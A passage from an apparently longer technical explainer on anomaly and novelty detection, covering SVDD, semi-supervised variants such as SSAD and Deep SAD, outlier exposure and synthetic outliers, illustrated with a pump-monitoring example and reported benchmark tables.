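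The number of normal records needed can be enormous. Suppose each of twenty measurements varies evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and τ is 0.5. The monitor accepts any point within 0.5 of a record. The ball this forms around each record fills only about one part in 40 million of the normal region, so keeping false alarms below 1 per cent takes at least 40 million records. With a single measurement, a few records would be enough. Real measurements usually depend on each other, which reduces the number needed.

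Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible without a gap if the two distributions do not overlap and either density has a known limit on how sharply it can change. In a third case, detection is possible if the distributions do not overlap, the normal region is convex, and the normal data have a density. The convex hull of the training records then becomes good enough with enough records, but nobody can say in advance how many that will take.

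None of these algorithms uses labelled outliers. They rely on assumptions about outliers, such as the value of τ, and the plant would have to justify those assumptions from its knowledge of the pump.

### Learning from unlabelled operating records

Blanchard, Lee and Scott show that the plant's unlabelled file of recent operating records can replace labelled outliers if some of the records come from faults.

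Let π be the unknown share of faults in the operating file. The density of its records is (1 − π)p + πq, and dividing by the normal density gives

(1 − π) + π(q/p).

This ratio rises whenever q/p rises, so the two rank inputs in the same order. At a given false alarm rate, the best rule for separating the healthy file from the operating file is therefore also the best rule for separating healthy records from faults. The plant can train an ordinary two-class classifier on the two files, with a limit on how many healthy records it flags. The plant doesn't need to know π or which operating records are faulty.

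With π at 10 per cent and the first two fault distributions from the earlier table, the files contain:

| Band | Healthy file | Operating file, faults mostly high | Operating file, faults mostly low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Middle | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| High | 5% | 12.5% | 5.5% |

The high band is clearly over-represented in one operating file and the low band in the other, so the classifier flags the right band each time. This works even though the faults overlap with normal readings, because an excess of high readings is abnormal even when each one looks normal. In ordinary classification with labels for both classes, unlabelled data typically help only slightly, but Blanchard and colleagues argue that in novelty detection such data are essential for guarantees that hold whatever Q is.

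The method requires π, the share of operating records that are faulty, to be above zero. It is more sensitive to error when π is small, because the upper bound on the excess miss rate grows in proportion to 1/π. If π is 1 per cent, a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points in separating the two files can add 10 percentage points to the miss rate.

The healthy part of the operating file must also follow the same distribution as the healthy file. If the operating records come from a hotter summer, the classifier will learn to flag hot weather. The guarantee applies only to the mixture of faults in the operating file, so it does not cover a kind of fault that first appears next year.

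If π is zero, the two files have the same distribution and the classifier can do no better than chance. To guard against this, Blanchard and colleagues propose adding a small proportion of uniform artificial points to the operating file. Real faults outweigh these points if there are any; otherwise the method finds a density level set, under the usual assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed.

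The two files also give a lower limit on π, the share of faults. In the example with mostly high faults, a rule that flags the high band accepts 95 per cent of healthy records and 87.5 per cent of operating records. The share of faults must be at least 1 − 0.875/0.95, or 7.9 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. There is no useful upper limit without further assumptions, because faults can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal running. The plant therefore cannot use this method to certify that a file contains no faults.

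### An assumption in place of a sample

Theory shows that a guarantee about the miss rate requires some information or assumption about outliers, but not that training requires known outliers. A reference distribution, a minimum gap or an unlabelled operating file can supply what the guarantee needs, as can labelled outliers.

To choose between flagging the high band and the low band, the plant only needs to know whether faults usually raise or lower the vibration. A maintenance engineer may know this from how the pump works, without any failure records. But if the engineer is wrong, the miss rate could be 90 per cent instead of 20, while the false alarm rate stays at exactly 5 per cent.

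## How are known outliers used in training?

A plant with fault records can use them to fit the model as well as to choose its settings. SVDD then has two kinds of constraint: normal records should lie inside the sphere, and known outliers should lie outside it.

### The sphere with outliers

Let i run over the normal records and l over the known outliers. Tax states the problem as

minimise R² + C₁ Σ ξᵢ + C₂ Σ ξₗ

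subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ, ‖φ(xₗ) − a‖² ≥ R² − ξₗ, and ξᵢ, ξₗ ≥ 0.

The slack ξₗ is how far an outlier's squared distance from the centre falls below R². C₁ sets the penalty for normal records outside the boundary, and C₂ sets the penalty for outliers inside it. Tax suggests setting C₁/C₂ to the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. This is only a rough guide because the penalties depend on squared distances, not the number of errors.

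The same derivation as for normal data gives

- Σ αᵢ − Σ αₗ = 1
- a = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ) − Σ αₗ φ(xₗ)
- 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C₁ and 0 ≤ αₗ ≤ C₂

In the weighted sum that defines the centre, normal records have positive weights and outliers have negative weights, so an outlier pushes the centre away from itself. When the signs are included in the weights, the dual problem and the test for a new input have the same form as they do without outliers.

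An outlier outside the sphere has zero weight, one on the surface has a weight between 0 and C₂, and one inside has the full weight C₂. As Tax points out, an outlier outside the boundary fitted to normal data alone therefore does not change the solution.

Outliers with non-zero weight also raise the limit on how many normal records can be rejected. The weights of the normal records add up to 1 + Σ αₗ instead of 1, where Σ αₗ is the total weight of the outliers. With C₁ = 1/(νn), up to νn(1 + Σ αₗ) normal records can lie outside the boundary, so ν no longer caps their share.

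### Relabelling one reading

With the linear kernel and no reading left out, the normal readings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 gave a region from 0 to 10. Suppose an engineer finds that 10 came from a fault and relabels it as an outlier, with C₁ = C₂ = 1. The centre moves to 1.5 and the radius shrinks to 1.5, so the region runs from 0 to 3.

The outlier has zero weight because it lies 8.5 units from the centre, so deleting it would have given the same boundary. All of the improvement comes from no longer treating 10 as normal, and an extra fault record at 50 or 1,000 would not change the boundary.

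Now suppose the known outlier is at 2.5. With a linear kernel the region is a single interval, which cannot contain both 2 and 3 without also containing 2.5. A Gaussian kernel can separate them. The solutions with C₁ = C₂ = 1 are:

| Kernel | Weights on 0, 1, 2, 3 | Weight on the outlier | Accepted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.7, 0, 0, 1 | −0.7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| Gaussian, s = 1 | 0.31, 0.14, 0.37, 0.46 | −0.29 | 0 to 1, about 1.3 to 2, and 2.5 to 3 |

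The linear solution rejects the normal reading at 3. If C₂ falls to 0.6, it accepts both 3 and the outlier. The Gaussian solution accepts all four normal readings, but it now rejects 1.2, although nobody has seen a fault there.

Both boundaries pass through the outlier. The linear one therefore accepts 2.4, and the Gaussian one accepts 2.6. Training with a known outlier that would otherwise fall inside moves the boundary just far enough to place the outlier on the edge, and the boundary can still accept slightly different faults.

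### Whether the problem stays convex

Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, point out that the outlier constraint is not convex. For example, a sphere of radius 2 keeps out an outlier at 5 if its centre is at 2 or 8, but not if its centre is at their average, 5. They warn that the dual problem may then have a different optimal value from the original (a duality gap), and they plot such a gap for a linear kernel. They prove that for kernels where K(x, x) is constant, such as the Gaussian, the dual matches that of a convex one-class SVM with signed labels.

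The difficulty is smaller than this suggests, even for other kernels. Let T = R² − ‖a‖². The outlier constraint becomes

‖φ(xₗ)‖² − 2a·φ(xₗ) ≥ T − ξₗ,

which is linear in a and T, and the quantity to minimise becomes T + ‖a‖² plus the penalties, which is convex. Görnitz and colleagues use the same substitution in an appendix, for a different purpose.

R² must still be nonnegative, but this constraint has no effect when C₁ is above 1/n, where n is the number of normal records. If R² were negative, raising it would reduce the penalties by more than it added to the objective. There should then be no duality gap, and in the linear example the primal and dual problems both have the value 3.0625. The gap in the plot probably appeared because the solver had not reached the optimum.

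### When a two-class classifier is better

An ordinary two-class support vector machine places its boundary in the widest gap between the two groups, and that boundary need not enclose either group. If normal readings run from 0 to 3 and the one known fault is at 10, a linear support vector machine puts the boundary at 6.5 and accepts everything below it, including 6 and −50. SVDD trained on the same data accepts only readings from 0 to 3.

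*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same weakness with blood pressure. If every known patient has high blood pressure, a classifier will accept a very low reading as healthy, because such readings are rare among healthy people but even rarer among the known patients. If the density at that reading is 0.01 for healthy people and 0.0001 for known patients, the ratio is 100, which strongly favours "healthy".

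To fix this, they add uniform artificial outliers to the known ones. If half the outlier class is uniform with density 1, the ratio drops to about 0.02 and the classifier flags the reading. The artificial points again act as a reference distribution, and the known outliers add detail where real faults have occurred.

Tax expects a two-class classifier to do very poorly when trained with only a few outliers, but to beat SVDD, which has to keep a closed boundary around the normal data, when there are many outliers and they represent those met in use. Tax mostly had in mind training sets with less than about 5 per cent outliers.

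Tax's experiment on the Iris, glass, sonar and imox datasets covered the second situation, because some of the methods had examples of the outlier classes in training. The average error rates across its thirteen tasks work out as follows:

| Method | Known outliers in training | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| SVDD, Gaussian kernel | No | 19.0% |
| SVDD, Gaussian kernel | Yes | 17.3% |
| Two-class support vector classifier, third-degree polynomial | Yes | 9.2% |
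| Two-class Parzen classifier | Yes | 7.6% |

The known outliers reduced SVDD's error in seven tasks and increased it in six. The largest reduction was on one glass class, from 28.6 to 11.7 per cent. On another glass class, the error rose from 27.1 to 32.7 per cent. Tax reports that some tasks needed careful tuning of C₁ and C₂, especially where the classes overlapped. With this many representative outliers, the two-class methods were clearly better.

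### Using labels on both sides

Görnitz and colleagues extended SVDD to training sets in which most records are unlabelled and an expert has labelled a few as normal or abnormal. Their method, semi-supervised anomaly detection (SSAD), solves

minimise R² − κγ + ηᵤ Σ ξᵢ + ηₗ Σ ξⱼ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ for each unlabelled record i,

yⱼ(‖φ(xⱼ) − a‖² − R²) ≤ −γ + ξⱼ for each labelled record j, and ξᵢ, ξⱼ ≥ 0.

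Here yⱼ is +1 for a normal record and −1 for an outlier. The margin γ is the amount by which a labelled record's squared distance should fall below R² if the record is normal, or exceed R² if it is an outlier. κ sets the reward for a wide margin, and ηᵤ and ηₗ set the penalties for violations by unlabelled and labelled records. The margin addresses the problem in the example, where the boundary stopped exactly at the known fault.

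They tested SSAD on web traffic recorded at a German research institute. Each training set contained 966 normal connections and 34 attacks. The score was the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, for false alarm rates below 1 per cent. It was scaled so that 100 is perfect.

All the methods did equally well on ordinary attacks, however many labels they had, because the attacks already lay far from normal traffic. The researchers then disguised the attacks by adding common web headers, which brought them closer to normal traffic. SVDD without labels now scored only 70, and SVDD with known outliers gained about 5 points. SSAD separated the disguised attacks almost perfectly once 15 per cent of the training records had labels. That is 150 records, of which only about five would be attacks in a random sample.

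The attacks in the test set belonged to different classes from those in training, but the attacks in both sets used the same disguise. The labels could therefore have helped the method detect attacks with that disguise, and attacks disguised differently might have been harder to detect.

### Asking an expert about borderline records

Labelling takes time, so an engineer wants to get the most from each label. In active learning, the algorithm selects a record, an expert labels it, and the algorithm refits the boundary. The simplest rule selects the record closest to the boundary. For the readings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, all unlabelled, the hard boundary passes through 0 and 10, so the rule selects one of those two. If the expert labels 10 as a fault, the region shrinks to 0–3.

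A rule based only on the boundary can miss a group of faults elsewhere. Görnitz and colleagues therefore add a second score based on each record's nearest neighbours. A neighbour counts as 1 if an expert has labelled it normal, 0.5 if it has no label, and 0 if it is a known outlier. The algorithm favours records with a low average, so it selects fewer from areas the expert has confirmed as normal and more from unexplored areas or near known faults.

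With a weighted combination of the two scores, SSAD achieved almost perfect separation when only 3 per cent of the disguised-attack training set was labelled (30 records instead of 150). SVDD with known outliers also improved, reaching a score of 85 with 15 per cent labelled.

In another test, Görnitz and colleagues used the labels only to set the threshold of an SVDD whose centre was the average of the training data. They set the new radius to the average distance of the labelled records from the centre. With 5 per cent of the data labelled, active selection gave a reasonable threshold, while random selection led to a false alarm rate of 50 per cent. The original threshold flagged everything. A plant with few labels could use them to correct the threshold without changing the rest of the model.

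### Deep SAD

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed kernel map with a neural network that learns to map normal data close to a centre c. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, added labels to this method and called the result Deep SAD. With n unlabelled and m labelled records, it trains the network φ to

minimise (1/(n + m)) [Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σ (‖φ(xⱼ) − c‖²)^yⱼ] + a penalty on large network weights.

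The exponent yⱼ is +1 for a labelled normal record, so the penalty is its squared distance. For an outlier, yⱼ is −1, and the penalty is 1 divided by the squared distance. An outlier at squared distance 0.1 adds 10 to the second sum, one at 1 adds 1, and one at 10 adds only 0.1. The setting η controls the weight of the labelled records.

In Deep SAD, as in SVDD, distant outliers have less influence, but their influence never reaches exactly zero. An outlier can also change the network's features and so move all the other records, whereas in kernel SVDD the feature map is fixed and an outlier can change only the sphere.

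Ruff and colleagues also tried rewarding the squared distance directly, but training diverged because the network could lower the loss without limit by pushing outliers farther away. The reciprocal avoids this because it cannot fall below zero. Before the main training, they set the centre to the average output of a partly trained network on the data, excluding the known outliers, and then kept it fixed.

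The outlier labels affect only training. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) describes a method for assigning p-values to a Deep SVDD network's detections and applies the same method to Deep SAD by substituting that model's trained network.

In one experiment on six standard tabular datasets, Ruff and colleagues drew the known outliers from the same pool as the test outliers. They trained on 60 per cent of the records, and known outliers made up 1 per cent of the training set. The scores below are AUCs averaged over ten runs. The AUC is the probability, in per cent, of ranking a random normal record above a random outlier.

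| Dataset | One-class SVM, no labels | SSAD, 1% | Deep SVDD, no labels | Deep SAD, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 84.5 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 75.9 |
| Cardio | 98.5 | 98.8 | 84.8 | 95.0 |
| Satellite | 95.1 | 96.2 | 79.8 | 91.5 |
| Satimage-2 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| Shuttle | 99.4 | 99.6 | 86.3 | 98.4 |
| Thyroid | 98.3 | 97.9 | 72.0 | 98.6 |

Labels improved the deep method by up to 26.6 points but the kernel method by at most 2.2. The one-class SVM trained without labels still outperformed Deep SAD trained with them on four of the six datasets. However, Ruff and colleagues chose the kernel methods' settings to maximise AUC on a tenth of the test set, so the one-class SVM also benefited from known outliers during tuning.

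### How many known outliers are enough?

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets. They used 70 per cent of each dataset for training and kept the same proportion of outliers in both parts, so the known outliers resembled the test ones. Then they varied the share of training outliers that had labels and left the others in the training set as contamination. The median AUCs were:

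| Type of method | 1% of outliers labelled | 5% of outliers labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised, including Deep SAD | 75.56 | 80.95 |
| Ordinary classifiers | 60.84 | 72.69 |

Most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised method with only 1 per cent of the outliers labelled, while most ordinary classifiers needed 10 per cent. *SetAD* (2025) also reports that most semi-supervised deep methods, including Deep SAD, improved as the labelled share rose from 1 to 2 to 5 per cent.

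The advantage depends on the type of outlier. When Han and colleagues generated outliers in clusters, which a few examples describe well, methods that used labels beat the best method without labels, the one-class SVM. When the outliers were scattered near the normal data, were scattered widely, or broke the usual relations between features, most methods that used labels did worse than the best method without labels for that type.

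Labels also reduce the harm from repeated outliers in the training data. When Han and colleagues included each outlier six times, the median AUC of the unlabelled methods fell by 16.43 per cent. The semi-supervised methods, which had labels for all the outliers in this test, had a drop of only 0.05 per cent. The same problem arises for the pump's monitor when its training data include a week of records from a failing bearing.

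A figure of 1 per cent could mean one labelled outlier in a small dataset or hundreds in a large one. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, studied the number of labelled outliers directly. They generated healthy records in three clusters along a line and faulty ones spread over a sphere around the middle cluster, with two or ten features per record. They then trained 14 detectors on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 records and tested them on 40,000.

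With fewer than 20 faulty records in training, methods that ignored the labels did best. With around 30 to 50, semi-supervised methods and ordinary classifiers improved sharply, but the semi-supervised methods had a clear advantage only with ten features. Adding more healthy records made little difference in most cases.

This was a hard test of whether labels help, because a few faults give little information about a whole sphere. *Label-Informed Outlier Detection Based on Granule Density* (2025) found that most semi-supervised methods could beat the leading method that used no labels with a handful of labelled outliers. Adding more outliers sometimes lowered performance, possibly because they conflicted with earlier ones. No single number of labelled outliers is therefore enough for every plant, and fewer are probably needed when faults resemble each other.

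Records from the same fault also shouldn't count separately. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) counts whole failure episodes in recordings from computer servers and a water-treatment test plant. With three or fewer episodes, classifiers had too little to learn from, but with five to seven they outperformed complex methods that use no labels. By this count, the 960 records from the pump's failing bearing are one episode.

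## What happens when training outliers differ from the novel inputs met later?

A detector can learn to recognise a recurring fault from a few recorded episodes. But known outliers cover only the faults that someone has managed to record, and a plant installs a monitor largely to catch faults that nobody foresaw. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that some data for safety-critical systems are too expensive or too dangerous to collect.

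Training outliers drawn from years of failure records can still differ from the faults met later. According to *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, failure archives over-represent severe, easily identified faults and often omit slow-drifting ones. For example, a seized bearing that stops a pump gets reported, but a seal that wears out over two years may never be logged.

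### A boundary pushed from one side

A known outlier can loosen the boundary on the opposite side. Suppose the pump has two sensors, and in normal operation the first always reads 0 while the second varies between −1 and 1. SVDD with a linear kernel fits the smallest circle around these records, centred at (0, 0) with radius 1.

Now add a known outlier at (0.5, 0), with penalties high enough to keep every training record on the correct side. The circle still has to enclose (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it can exclude the outlier only by moving left and growing. If the centre is at (−c, 0), then

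R² = 1 + c² and (0.5 + c)² ≥ 1 + c²,

which requires c to be at least 0.75. The new circle has its centre at (−0.75, 0) and a radius of 1.25.

| | Normal data alone | With the known outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted readings on the first sensor, with the second at 0 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0.5 |
| Accepted area | 3.14 | 4.91 |

The boundary is tighter on the right, but the monitor no longer detects a fault that moves the first sensor to −1.5. A Gaussian kernel limits this loosening because it can bend the boundary locally. With a width of 2, the accepted range on the first sensor changes from [−0.72, 0.72] to [−0.76, 0.5]. Only outliers close to the normal data can loosen the boundary, because those already outside it do not affect SVDD.

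An ordinary classifier doesn't have to enclose the normal data, so it can ignore whole directions in which the inputs vary. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) shows this with coloured digits. The normal images were red digits and the digit one in any colour, and the only outliers in training were blue. The classifier learned to detect blue but failed to generalise to other colours.

### Training on shirts and missing boots

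In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) measured how training on one kind of known outlier affects the detection of other kinds. In one experiment, they trained Deep SVDD on 6,000 pictures of tops, which served as the normal data, and Deep SAD on the same pictures plus 600 of another type of clothing. They set each detector's threshold for a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and tested every other type separately. The table gives the percentage of each type that each detector flagged, averaged over 100 runs.

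| Type tested | No outliers in training | Shirts | Sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9 | 71 | 11 | 69 |
| Pullover | 13 | 90 | 13 | 90 |
| Coat | 14 | 92 | 13 | 91 |
| Dress | 17 | 24 | 16 | 23 |
| Bag | 49 | 38 | 80 | 63 |
| Trousers | 32 | 7 | 31 | 5 |
| Boot | 92 | 29 | 100 | 95 |
| Sandal | 30 | 26 | 99 | 92 |
| Sneaker | 55 | 12 | 100 | 100 |

Training with shirts as the known outliers made the detector much better at flagging pullovers and coats, which look like shirts, but the share of boots it flagged fell from 92 to 29 per cent. The average share flagged across the eight types absent from training rose only from 38 to 40 per cent, so the average alone would have hidden both changes.

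Training on sneakers did little harm to any type. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference between shirts and sneakers to how closely each resembles tops. Shirts look like tops, so separating the two forces a large change in how the network scores everything, while sneakers are already easy to tell apart. This resembles the SVDD example, where only a nearby outlier moved the boundary.

Mixing the two types kept most of the gains and removed most of the losses. Trousers were the exception, at 5 per cent. Training on a broader collection of outliers is therefore safer, but it can still make detection of some kinds of novel input worse than training on none.

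Ye and colleagues saw similar trends across the models and datasets they tried, not just with Deep SAD, but the losses were sometimes smaller. With an autoencoder, a network that flags inputs it cannot reconstruct well, training on shirts reduced the share of boots flagged only from 98 to 90 per cent.

### Outlier exposure

One response is to train on so many different outliers that no single kind dominates. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took an image classifier and trained it further to spread its probability evenly over the classes when shown outliers from a large, unrelated set of images. A monitor then flags any input for which no class gets a high probability.

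They removed images that overlapped with the test data and did not tune the method to the outliers used in testing. The table shows the false alarm rate, averaged over several test sets, when the threshold catches 95 per cent of novel inputs.

| Normal images | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
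| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The outliers did not have to resemble the novel inputs. A network trained on house numbers and exposed to natural photographs became better at detecting emojis. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their quantity. With ten outlier classes from CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 detector averaged 78.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The average rose to 85.1 with 30 classes and 85.3 with 50. Reducing the main outlier set to 50,000 images made almost no difference.

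Artificial outliers did worse than real ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to normal images and used the results as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything new. Images from a generative network also helped much less than real images.

This is strong evidence that training outliers can improve the detection of other kinds of outlier. The classifiers in the table relied on labels for the classes within the normal data, which a one-class boundary doesn't have. But outlier exposure also worked when Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to a model that estimates how probable an image is and needs no class labels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it cut the average false alarm rate when catching 95 per cent of novel inputs from 66.6 to 46.4 per cent.

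### A few images, or one

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on one-class problems, where the normal data have no class labels. They treated one class of photograph as normal and the other classes as novel, and took training outliers from classes that did not appear in the test. They compared an ordinary two-class classifier with a hypersphere classifier, a variant of Deep SAD.

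On 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best earlier method had an AUC of 91.6. With the full set of outliers, the ordinary classifier reached 97.7 and the hypersphere classifier 97.3. About 256 random outlier images were enough for the ordinary classifier to beat the best earlier method. With fewer than about 32, the hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary one, which would fit with the idea that enclosing the normal data protects against an unrepresentative sample of outliers.

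They then looked for the best and worst single outlier image for each of ten classes. With the hypersphere classifier, the best images gave an average AUC of 79.3 and the worst gave 39.2, which is below chance. The ordinary classifier averaged 75.5 and 26.3. The best image worked about as well as 32 random ones, but they found it by checking performance on the test outliers. Operators of a plant with only one fault record can't make that check, so they can't tell whether the record is a good one to train on.

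When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the test, so that all classes but one were normal, the normal data was more varied and a few hundred outlier images were no longer enough for strong performance. Subtle anomalies were a bigger problem. On MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with defects such as damaged screws, the hypersphere classifier's score changed little as more random photographs were added as outliers. It scored about 70 even with the full set, while a method that used no such outliers scored about 99.

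### Why photographs are a favourable case

In the ImageNet test, the training outliers and the novel inputs showed different objects, but both were ordinary photographs, so the outliers came from the same broad population as the test images. Such photographs are available online in almost unlimited numbers, but there is no comparable archive of pump failures. Liznerski and colleagues make the same point about manufacturing, where pictures of cats and trucks are less useful than industrial images, which are hard to obtain.

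*RODEO* (2025) compares three sources of training outliers on several kinds of image. The scores are AUCs on unaltered test images.

| Normal data | Random noise | ImageNet photographs | Outliers adapted to the normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Head CT scans | 59.0 | 61.8 | 87.3 |
| Brain MRI scans | 45.3 | 69.3 | 76.3 |
| MVTec | 41.9 | 64.6 | 61.5 |

On CIFAR-10, ready-made photographs worked as well as adapted outliers. On head scans, the photographs were barely better than noise, because a network learns little about abnormal scans by learning to tell scans from ordinary photographs. Adapted outliers did not help on MVTec, so adapting them to the normal data isn't a general solution.

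A network can also learn the wrong distinction when the outliers come from a different source. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained this way tend to learn differences between the datasets. At the pump, if all the fault records came from a newer sensor with less background noise, the monitor might learn to recognize that sensor instead of the faults.

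Training on known outliers can improve novelty detection but make a system worse at its main task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure improved detection on most tests with new kinds of object, though not on handwritten digits. But it cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar kinds of object whose appearance had changed. This happens when one network both classifies objects and detects new kinds, because training on outliers makes it less certain over a wide range of inputs. A separate one-class boundary would leave the main network unchanged.

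### Outliers generated near the edge

If suitable outliers are unavailable, an engineer can generate them just outside the normal data and use them in training, not only to choose settings. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, do this inside a network that classifies images:

1. For each class, find the directions in which the network's features vary least.
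2. Move away from the class average along those directions.
3. Stop at a distance score between the 95th and 99th percentiles of scores for normal examples that were set aside.
4. Train the network to separate the resulting points from normal inputs.

Suppose two pump features follow independent bell curves, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The method would leave the first feature unchanged and place outliers about 2.4 to 3 units from the average on the second. A shift of 3 units is routine for the first feature but rare for the second. A fault that pushed only the first feature to 100 would have no artificial outliers near it, so the method still depends on an assumption about where faults lie.

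Karzanov and Detyniecki compared their method with an earlier one that draws outliers from the tails of bell curves fitted to the features. The novel inputs belonged to the same field as the normal data but were absent from training. The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| Novel inputs | No outliers | Bell-curve tails | Karzanov and Detyniecki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in the wrong colours | 32.5% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
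| Unfamiliar dog breeds | 80.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Defects in manufactured objects | 27.7% | 70.8% | 23.1% |
| Other eye diseases | 81.5% | 80.0% | 73.0% |

These results show that generated outliers can improve detection of unseen kinds, sometimes by a lot, but that badly placed ones can do serious harm. The earlier method more than doubled the miss rate for manufacturing defects. The newer method avoided this but still missed nearly three quarters of the eye diseases. Another generator in the comparison missed only 3.1 per cent of the manufacturing defects.

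Training on outliers close to the normal data does not necessarily help a network detect distant ones, and it may not even help most near the boundary. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers, detection of the hardest anomalies improved but detection of noise became slightly worse. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a method that generates outliers near the boundary beat every method it was compared with on inputs very different from the normal data. On inputs similar to the normal data it was only competitive, though some of the other methods had trained on over 1.2 million images and it had used 50,000.

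Artificial outliers can also fill the gaps around known ones. Lau and colleagues tested their mix of known and uniform artificial outliers on 24 unseen categories. An ordinary neural-network classifier trained with the mix did better on 19 of them than one trained with known outliers alone. On denial-of-service attacks in network traffic, its average precision rose from 0.345, below the 0.431 of random guessing, to 0.793. Deep SAD improved on only nine of the 24. It already keeps normal data together, so random points may help it less.

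### When known outliers help, do nothing or do harm

All three outcomes occur in the radio data from the study by Ye and colleagues. The normal data were ordinary use of a mobile network, and the outliers were four kinds of misuse, two narrowband and two wideband. The table shows the percentage of each kind that the detector flagged.

| Kind of misuse | No outliers in training | One narrowband kind (10 ms) | One wideband kind (unblocked) |
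|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3 | 99 | 6 |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2 | 93 | 3 |
| Wideband, blocked | 99 | 38 | 100 |
| Wideband, unblocked | 99 | 50 | 100 |

Training on one kind of narrowband misuse helped the detector find the other kind, because the two are similar. Training on wideband misuse did almost nothing, since the detector could already find it and the examples provided little information about narrowband misuse. But narrowband misuse lay close to normal use, and training on it changed the scores so much that the detector lost most of its ability to find wideband misuse.

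For the pump, fault records are therefore most useful when the same fault, or one with similar effects on the sensors, is likely to recur, but they also help when they cover many unrelated faults. They add little if the monitor already catches those faults and future ones will look different. The riskiest records to train on are those of a single kind of fault that closely resembles normal running, though this is also the kind for which the plant most needs labels.

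The plant can avoid this trade-off by keeping the monitor fitted to normal data and adding a second one for known faults. If an alarm from either counts, the pair detects at least as many faults of each kind as the better monitor does alone. In the radio example, combining the first and second columns would give detection rates of at least 99, 93, 99 and 99 per cent. The false-alarm rate would also rise, to as much as 10 per cent if each monitor's rate is 5 per cent.

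How a one-class method is combined with a classifier matters. Lau and colleagues tried nine combinations in which a one-class method first picked out inputs that resembled the training data, which included the known outliers, and a classifier then separated normal from abnormal. These performed no better than chance. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), on anomalies in networks of linked records, uses a separate description of normal data during training. An unlabelled record can count as normal only if it lies within that description, which stops the detector from learning to accept an unfamiliar anomaly.

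### Testing on kinds left out of training

A random split of the fault records puts every kind of fault in both the training and test sets, so the test measures only how well the monitor recognises familiar faults. The engineer has to leave whole kinds of fault out of the training set to estimate performance on unforeseen ones.

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes a test that makes one class of anomaly available for training and keeps all the others for testing. It also controls the proportion of unseen kinds in the test set, which can reverse the result. Suppose 90 per cent of the test outliers in the clothing example are shirts and 10 per cent are boots. Training on shirts then raises the share of all outliers flagged from 17 to 67 per cent, although the share of boots flagged falls by more than two thirds.

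A plant with records of worn bearings, cracked impellers, imbalance and misalignment could run the test as follows:

1. Leave out every record of one kind, including those used to choose features and settings.
2. Train one monitor with the other three kinds and another with normal data alone.
3. Set both thresholds on held-out normal records to give the same false alarm rate.
4. Measure each monitor's miss rate on the missing kind, then repeat for the other three.

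The engineer must compare a monitor trained with outliers against one trained on normal data alone to tell whether the outliers helped. The engineer should report results for each kind of novel input separately and give the worst result as well as the average.

Near and far novelty also need separate results. Almost any monitor will detect a disconnected sensor, because its readings look nothing like normal running, but a slight imbalance is much harder to detect. Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that research has focused too heavily on far novelty, such as testing an animal classifier on pictures of industrial objects. The engineer can rank the kinds of fault by their distance from the normal records. Their distance from the training outliers also matters, since the largest losses in the clothing experiment were among types unlike those outliers.

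Small numbers limit what the test can establish. If the monitor catches all 20 independent records of a kind of fault left out of training, its true miss rate for that kind could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With four kinds of fault on file, the plant has only four examples of how well the monitor detects a new kind. All four were also noticeable enough for somebody to record, so the results may be too optimistic for faults that leave fainter traces.

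## How do these boundaries perform on images, sensor streams and language models?

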